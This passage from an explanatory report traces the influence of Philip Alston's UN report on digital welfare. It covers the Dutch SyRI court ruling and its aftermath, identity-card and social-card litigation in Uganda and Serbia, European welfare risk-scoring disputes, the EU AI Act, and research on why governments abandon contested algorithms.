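Officials announced five SyRI projects under the new law, all in what the State called "problem districts". Van Veen describes the hearing on 29 October 2019 in the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State*. The judges asked why the projects targeted these districts. They pointed out that many people in Bloemendaal, one of the country's richest municipalities, enjoy classical concerts, while many people in a problem district receive benefits, and asked why receiving benefits justified using SyRI. The State's lawyer conceded that the agencies usually had no specific evidence of more fraud in the chosen districts. The agencies chose those districts because more people there were on benefits.

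The projects seem to have achieved little. Privacy First's *Court hearing in case against System Risk Indication (SyRI)* reports that the newspaper *de Volkskrant* obtained evaluations of the projects in June 2019 and found that they had covered tens of thousands of people without catching any fraudsters. Privacy First was one of the claimants, but the finding is the newspaper's. The reasons included faulty analysis, disagreements within government and a shortage of staff and time at the agencies, so the result does not prove that the risk model was useless.

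Rotterdam's mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, stopped the project in two of the city's districts that summer. According to Privacy First, the ministry had wanted to include police and healthcare data, and the city had not. The SyRI rules appear to allow neither. The police could receive risk reports but not supply data, and the only health item on the list of permitted data was whether a person had insurance.

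### Why the court ruled against the State

A coalition of civil society groups sued the Dutch state in March 2018, and the country's largest trade union, the FNV, joined them later that year. They relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which protects private life. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. Article 8 allows a state to do this only if the interference has a basis in law, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate.

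The judges ruled on 5 February 2020 and began by accepting much of the State's case. They reasoned that the government should use new technology against fraud because social security depends on public money and public trust. The State had put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion, and the claimants did not contest these figures. The judges agreed there was a "pressing social need" for measures of this kind. The claimants argued that the projects had produced nothing, but this did not sway the judges, because Article 8 does not require a state to establish in advance that a measure works.

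The State lost on the next question, whether the law struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, mainly because it kept SyRI's workings secret. It told the judges that SyRI was a "simple decision tree" that compared existing facts, but it would not disclose the risk model or the indicators even to them. Its lawyer feared that claimants would game the system, and said they might leave their taps running if they knew that officials looked at water use. The judges concluded that they could not check the State's description. People with a risk report against them also could not see what they had to rebut.

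Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The State replied that human analysts looked for mistakes before any report went out. The judges thought this was not enough, because the analysts' method was secret too.

The judges also objected to the amount of data SyRI could use. The claimants had called SyRI a dragnet, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider it a good example of the "unrestricted data-matching" in Alston's dystopia. The judges did not go that far, because the rules limited the data to 17 categories and did not allow random collection. But the list was so broad that they found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" outside it. Each agency judged only whether its own records were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined file before a project began. The steering group could not provide this check, because its advice was not binding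 and its members had an interest in catching fraud. The State had also not carried out a privacy assessment for each project, although there had been only five projects.

The court therefore held that the legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and breached Article 8. It declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect, which left the minister without a legal basis for using the system.

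### What the court left open

The ruling was narrower than some reactions to it suggested. Alston applauded "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow" in a press release in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius think the ruling's immediate effects were limited because the judges tied their reasoning closely to the facts of SyRI.

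The judges did not forbid risk profiling. They distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which other courts had approved of officials comparing a limited set of data using profiles with an objective justification. They objected to keeping the model secret "without further legal safeguards to compensate", but did not rule out a secret model altogether, so a future government might satisfy them by letting an independent body inspect what the public cannot see.

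The court found a risk of discrimination, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it could not test this without the model. It held that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life, even if no penalty followed. It declined to decide whether a report was an automated decision of the kind that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits.

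The court denied several of the claimants' requests. It refused to order the State to publish its risk models or destroy the data it had collected, and it left in place the separate provision that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud without using SyRI. It also dismissed the claims of two well-known writers, Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, because they could not point to any concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data. An ordinary resident would have faced the same obstacle, since the State did not have to tell people whose records it had used, so in practice only organisations could bring this challenge.

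### How much did Alston's brief matter?

Van Veen, who helped prepare the brief, credits it with directly influencing the result. He wrote for OpenGlobalRights that the court referred to the brief and concluded that targeting poor districts may lead to unjustified exclusion, discrimination and stigma. His summary combines separate passages of the judgment. The judges took the warning about exclusion and discrimination from the Council of State. In paragraph 6.92, they set out the claimants' argument that searching only problem areas turns up more irregularities there and so confirms the areas' bad reputation, and they noted that the union and the UN Special Rapporteur supported this view.

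The court's own finding, in paragraph 6.93, is more cautious. The court held that using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But it also found that, because SyRI processed so much data and used risk profiles, it might inadvertently make links based on bias, such as bias about a person's low social status or immigrant background.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the brief "probably influential" and note that UN officials rarely submit one to a Dutch court. It may have influenced the judges, who asked a question about Bloemendaal that was close to Alston's complaint about better-off areas. But the written judgment offers little evidence of this, since it mentions the Special Rapporteur only in paragraph 6.92 and does not address the right to social security, his main addition to the case. Leijten regrets that omission but finds it understandable, because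 Dutch courts generally cannot apply international social rights directly, as they can Article 8. She also thinks the stigmatisation of people on benefits received little attention.

The brief had a clearer effect on publicity. Van Veen recalls that press coverage surged after it appeared, as it had in the summer of 2019, when the union campaigned in two poor districts of Rotterdam.

### The benefits scandal and a new law

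The government announced on 23 April 2020 that it would not appeal. Less than a week later it sent Parliament a bill on data sharing, the Data Processing by Partnerships Act (WGS in Dutch). In an open letter to the cabinet, Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), the coalition that had defeated SyRI objected that the bill set even fewer limits than the SyRI law. It would let ministers create new partnerships by decree to combat serious crime and large-scale misuse of public money, and it did not specify which public and private bodies could join or what data they could exchange.

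The letter cited the childcare benefits scandal, which SyRI did not cause, as a warning. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded that many of them repay their childcare support in full, sometimes because of a small mistake on a form. According to the coalition, parents who asked for their files received thick folders with most of the text blacked out. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

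Later that year, Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* examined the tax authority's risk model. It found that the model had treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor when selecting applications for checks, and that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no explanation of the score. These findings support the judges' view that a secret model can hide discrimination and that a human check may fail to catch it. They are not evidence that SyRI discriminated, since the two systems were separate.

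The lower house (Tweede Kamer) passed the WGS on 17 December 2020, the same day a parliamentary inquiry published its findings on the benefits scandal. The Senate asked the Council of State for further advice and did not approve the bill until June 2024. By then, the data protection authority had judged the proposal more damaging than the SyRI law, according to NJCM (2022), the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the lead claimant against SyRI. The authority was criticising a draft, and Computable, a Dutch technology publication, reports that the government amended the bill before it passed. Shortly before the Senate vote, Jesse Six Dijkstra, a member of the lower house, still warned of "a very real risk" that the state would repeat the mistakes of the benefits scandal, according to the Tweede Kamer record.

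The WGS took effect on 1 March 2025 and succeeds SyRI more in method than in purpose. The Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024) describes rules for four existing partnerships, which deal mainly with organised crime, money laundering and criminal assets rather than welfare fraud. But one of them, the Care and Safety Houses, handles domestic violence, youth crime and people whose behaviour is seriously confused, so the law still affects many vulnerable people. Unlike SyRI, the law also covers data from private organisations.

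Some of the law's safeguards address the court's objections. People receive a notice when the partnerships exchange their data, which SyRI's rules did not require. The law also provides for a committee to advise on whether the partnerships' methods are lawful. Members of parliament complained in a Tweede Kamer document that the committee would not check each data transfer beforehand, which made later checks especially important. The first compulsory privacy audits are due in March 2027, two years after the law took effect, and then every four years.

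## What influence has the report had on campaigns, courts and law?

Alston's term ended in the spring of 2020, but van Veen's project at New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (CHRGJ) kept working on the subject. According to CHRGJ's *Advancing Accountability*, this work "originated in" what Alston's team had done for the UN. The centre has since made submissions to courts, written to the World Bank and its donors about identity systems, and sent comments to two US government bodies on digital identity and biometrics.

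The strongest evidence of influence is that some of the same people made the same argument in new countries. *Contesting the Foundations of Digital Public Infrastructure* (Cioffi, Adelmant and colleagues, 2023) compared lawsuits over government digital platforms in Uganda, Mexico, Kenya and Serbia. The centre took part in the Ugandan and Serbian cases, neither of which has yet succeeded.

### Identity cards in Uganda

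Ugandans need a national identity card, known as Ndaga Muntu, to use public health centres, collect benefits or open a bank account. CHRGJ's *Everyone Counts Initiative* describes a seven-month study of the system that the centre carried out with two Ugandan groups, the Initiative for Social and Economic Rights (ISER) and Unwanted Witness. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), the resulting study, which Van Veen co-wrote, estimates that up to a third of adults had no card. At least 50,000 of the country's roughly 200,000 people over 80 either had no card or had one with mistakes that disqualified them from the old-age grant. One 88-year-old man could not get the grant because the register gave his age as 79.

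In March 2021 the government announced that people would need the card to get a Covid-19 vaccine. The two Ugandan groups sued, relying on the study, and the government soon dropped the rule, according to the centre's press release on the study.

A broader lawsuit followed in April 2022. According to Unwanted Witness' *Civil Society sues Government over Ndaga Muntu National ID* (2022), the claimants wanted the government to accept other forms of identification for essential services, but did not ask the High Court to abolish the card.

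Alston offered the court a 32-page amicus brief. He argued that international law obliges Uganda to protect access to health care and social security, that the government bears a high burden of proof for any measure that excludes people, and that the harm was likely to fall mostly on the poor. The Attorney General and the registration authority objected to his taking part. But Judge Boniface Wamala admitted the brief in March 2023, holding that its benefits outweighed any opposition (CHRGJ, *Prominent human rights expert admitted as amicus curiae in groundbreaking legal challenge*, 2023).

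The claimants lost. According to *The Ghost in the Machine*, an article on the website GlobalSouth.AI, the court left the system unchanged in its ruling of 10 June 2025, reasoning that Ndaga Muntu was not a "digital ID system" because it works mainly offline. The article is a secondary account and strongly critical of the ruling, but ISER also complains, in the title of a statement the article cites, that the court failed to see the need for reform.

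The court's description of the system has some basis. The 2021 study itself found health workers copying card details into paper booklets, and remote areas without fingerprint scanners, electricity or internet. But clinics turned people away because the card was compulsory, and they didn't need a computer to do so.

Little has changed since. In *Centre Human Rights in Uganda's Digital National Identification System* (2026), ISER welcomed a registration drive that had added 6.4 million people, but said that 10 million remained unregistered and 5.4 million printed cards had not been collected. Correcting some errors costs up to 200,000 shillings (about 57 dollars), nearly two months' income for someone at the national poverty line. ISER was still asking the government to accept other identification, as it had in 2022.

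### Serbia's Social Card Law

Serbia's Social Card Law took effect on 1 March 2022. It created a single registry of data on people who claim benefits and provided for automated decisions about who qualifies. A Serbian group, the A 11 Initiative for Economic and Social Rights, challenged the law before the Constitutional Court. That November the New York project, Amnesty International and six other organisations submitted a legal opinion supporting the challenge.

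ESCR-Net's *Legal Opinion on International and Comparative Human Rights Law* (2022) begins with the right to social security. It observes that the law promises a "fairer distribution of social assistance" but seems aimed mainly at removing people from the rolls. It also relies on equality, privacy, due process and the right to a remedy. According to Amnesty International's 2023 summary of the privacy argument, the state collects too much data, and its algorithms lack transparency and safeguards. Alston's report often compares countries, and Victoria Adelmant of the New York project did the same when she told ESCR-Net that digital welfare had worsened exclusion "from the United Kingdom to India".

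A 11 used government data to estimate that up to 27,000 people, about 15 per cent of recipients, had lost benefits since the law took effect, according to Daily Sabah. Officials attributed the fall to a stronger economy. The total alone doesn't show who is right, but individual cases show how the registry can go wrong. In Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation*, a father called Bogdan recalls officials telling him in March 2023 that he had 90,000 dinars (770 euros) in the bank, which was too much. He said that he had no bank account, and the social work centre replied that he had to prove it. His case closely resembles the reversed accountability that Alston had described.

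The Constitutional Court seems not to have ruled. Biljana Đorđević, an opposition member of parliament, filed her own submission against the law. In July 2026 she complained about the court's general record, saying it had ignored many opposition requests for years, as Jakonic reported in *Đorđević* (2026).

### What campaigners took from the report

Advocacy groups cited the report widely, but some of them had also supplied material for it. AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, sent Alston a submission that he quoted several times. Kayser-Bril, writing for the group, expected the report to have little short-term effect on welfare policy. He saw its sharpness as a sign that academics increasingly agreed that automated decisions in government are not neutral.

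The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups, made a joint submission to Alston with Derechos Digitales and Media Matters for Democracy. APC later noted that he had taken up several of their concerns, including the exclusion of people without good internet access and technology companies' freedom from oversight. Because campaigners raised these concerns before Alston publicised them, their later appearance in campaigns is weak evidence that he changed anyone's mind, though he did give them the authority of a UN office.

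APC used the report mainly to answer the charge that digital rights are a "luxury issue" for people in rich countries or those whose basic needs are met. APC gave the example of a Chilean school meals programme that asked children for their fingerprints. Chile's Supreme Court required the consent of a parent or guardian, but APC objected that this made a child's meal depend on that consent. The idea that digital rights include social and economic rights was already circulating among campaigners at the Berlin consultation.

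Privacy International quoted Alston's "zombie-like" warning on the day the Hague court stopped SyRI. In *The SyRI case*, the group linked the judgment to austerity and to deaths in Britain and India after people lost their benefits, but still presented the result as a victory for privacy. It later gave expert evidence in a Ugandan case in which the claimants relied on older people's rights to health and social security, according to its *ISER & Others v Attorney General of Uganda & Another*.

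Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International did more work on digital welfare after 2019. Human Rights Watch studied Universal Credit in 2020 and a World Bank-backed cash transfer algorithm in Jordan in 2023, while Amnesty examined the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and then Serbia. Amnesty's part in the Serbian legal opinion is a documented link with the New York project. The other studies share the report's subject, but this is weaker evidence of its influence because the scandals themselves gave both organisations enough reason to investigate.

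The people closest to Alston have pushed hardest in court for the argument based on social and economic rights. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights gateway or gatekeeper* called the Ugandan case novel because it centred on those rights. So far, this argument has had less success than the privacy argument that defeated SyRI.

### Challenges in Denmark, Sweden and France

Later European disputes concern the risk scoring that Alston had criticised, but there is no proof that his report caused them.

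In November 2024 Amnesty International reported that Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, used up to 60 models to pick out people for fraud investigations. One was meant to predict whether claimants who said they were single really lived alone, and another used data on ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty argued that this amounted to social scoring, and the agency disagreed.

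The same month, the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of a Swedish model that flagged parents who claimed a benefit for looking after sick children. The model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without university degrees.

In October 2024, 15 organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to stop the family benefits fund from scoring claimants. Low income, unemployment and living in a poor district all raised a person's score. The organisations based their case on data protection and discrimination, arguments closer to those that defeated SyRI than to Alston's arguments about social security.

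A resident of Banja Luka challenged the rulebook for a database of welfare and other cash benefits in Republika Srpska, one of the two entities of Bosnia and Herzegovina. In October 2026 the entity's Constitutional Court found that the finance ministry had no legal basis for issuing the rulebook, according to Klix.ba's *Banjalučanin osporio pravilnik o socijalnoj karti i dobio pred Ustavnim sudom* (2026). Alston had also called for a legal basis, but requiring one is an ordinary rule of public law, so the court could have reached the same result without him.

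### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans "social scoring". The ban covers rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or harms them in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. It has applied to public authorities and companies since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's guidance gives the example of a welfare agency that estimates the risk of fraud from irrelevant facts, such as the nationality of a claimant's spouse.

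The Act permits the use of other AI systems to decide who receives essential public benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits, but classes these systems as "high-risk". Their makers must manage risks, check data quality and make human oversight possible. A public body must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but after a Commission proposal in November 2025 the EU moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted gives public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

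Even then, the Act may miss some of the worst cases in Alston's report. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it would probably not cover Universal Credit's calculator or robodebt's income averaging.

Alston asked for binding law in place of voluntary ethics codes, and the EU's AI Act partly provides it. But in June 2019, four months before he presented his report, an expert group appointed by the European Commission had already recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The Act's preamble cites that group's ethics guidelines and does not mention Alston.

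Campaigners raised Alston's subject during the negotiations. In November 2021 Human Rights Watch criticised the draft for failing to protect people who depend on benefits. It used cases from six countries, including the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and the United Kingdom, all of which appear in Alston's report. The overlap is consistent with some indirect influence on the debate, but doesn't connect him to any particular provision.

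### Little follow-up at the UN

The General Assembly's Third Committee adopted more than 60 resolutions in the 2019 session at which Alston spoke, and Social Watch found that only one addressed digital technologies. That resolution, a Russian proposal on the criminal use of information technology, did not concern welfare and later led to a cybercrime treaty. The count slightly understates the Assembly's attention to digital issues, because the Assembly has usually adopted its resolution on privacy in the digital age in even-numbered years.

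Social Watch also criticised the UN's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma of Alibaba. In 2019 the panel proposed values such as "respect" and "human-centredness" to guide digital cooperation. Social Watch objected that these values did not reflect binding human rights obligations. Alston made much the same objection to corporate ethics codes. The Secretary-General nonetheless promoted the panel's recommendations.

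Alston's successor, Olivier De Schutter, took up part of the theme in a 2022 report on why people do not receive benefits they are entitled to. He treated online applications as one barrier among several and also saw promise in granting benefits automatically. This second idea is closer to the constructive use of technology that Alston called for in the last paragraph of his report than to the dystopia he warned of.

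Elena Carolina Díaz Galán took over as rapporteur in May 2026. In an October interview, CIVICUS's *Poverty* (2026), Díaz Galán listed the role of local authorities, poverty in cities, inequality and the situation of women and girls as priorities, but not digital welfare. The new rapporteur's first report to the General Assembly is about urbanisation. Six months is too short to judge a whole mandate.

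Digitisation has become a concern of development policy worldwide. The World Bank's *Digitalization of Social Assistance Payments*, a 2026 survey, covers 383 programmes in 123 countries. The survey is about payment methods, and sending a grant to a bank account or mobile phone is much less intrusive than scoring people for fraud. But its breadth shows how many more governments now face the kind of choices Alston described. In 2022 the New York centre argued that the World Bank was helping to create a consensus in favour of digital identity systems without enough regard for the harm they can do.

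### What makes governments withdraw a system?

Research on abandoned algorithms suggests that a report like Alston's can help a campaign but is rarely enough. In *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues used news reports, court documents and other public sources to build timelines for 40 systems that critics wanted to stop, in fields from hiring and policing to welfare. By the time they wrote, 24 of the systems had been abandoned. The researchers chose well-documented cases and did not aim for a representative sample, so this is not a general success rate.

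Researchers found that campaigns tend to pass through six phases, often going back and forth between them. People discover a harm, gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the system's owners, who may then decide to abandon the system and finally stop using it. Visible criticism, public access to the system and the regulatory environment all affected the outcome. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut disabled people's hours of home care, and no one in the state government could explain the cut to a claimant who asked. Ending its use took three years of pressure from claimants, lawyers and journalists, as well as a state court ruling. Alston's report belongs mainly to the publicity phase, and his SyRI brief also had much of its effect there.

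In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries from 2012 to 2025 and recorded how much evidence about the system the claimants obtained. Stewart counted a case as successful if the claimants obtained a favourable judgment or regulatory finding, a court order or a settlement of at least 50,000 dollars, even if the owner did not withdraw the system.

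| Evidence obtained | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Claimants with at least some evidence won 93 per cent of finished cases, and those with none won 9 per cent, though the second figure is based on only 11 cases. Even if every open case without evidence succeeded and every other open case failed, claimants with evidence would still have the higher success rate, at 72 per cent compared with 64 per cent.

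Selection is a larger problem, because strong cases may attract good lawyers who then obtain the evidence, and many weak claims never reach a court. Stewart also coded the cases alone and, when a case was doubtful, counted claimants as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. That could make access look more decisive than it is. Stewart accepts that the figures do not show that access causes success.

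Stewart proposes letting people test a system by changing the inputs and seeing whether the decision changes. A claimant could find out, for example, whether a different address would have lowered their fraud score, without the agency having to publish its code. This would go further than the explanations many transparency rules require, which don't let a claimant check whether the score was right.

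SyRI does not fit the pattern, because the claimants won without seeing its risk model. Secrecy helps a government when claimants have to prove that a system is unfair, but a government that has to justify the system can lose because it kept the system's workings secret. Alston had asked the Ugandan court to put the burden of justifying the system on the government.
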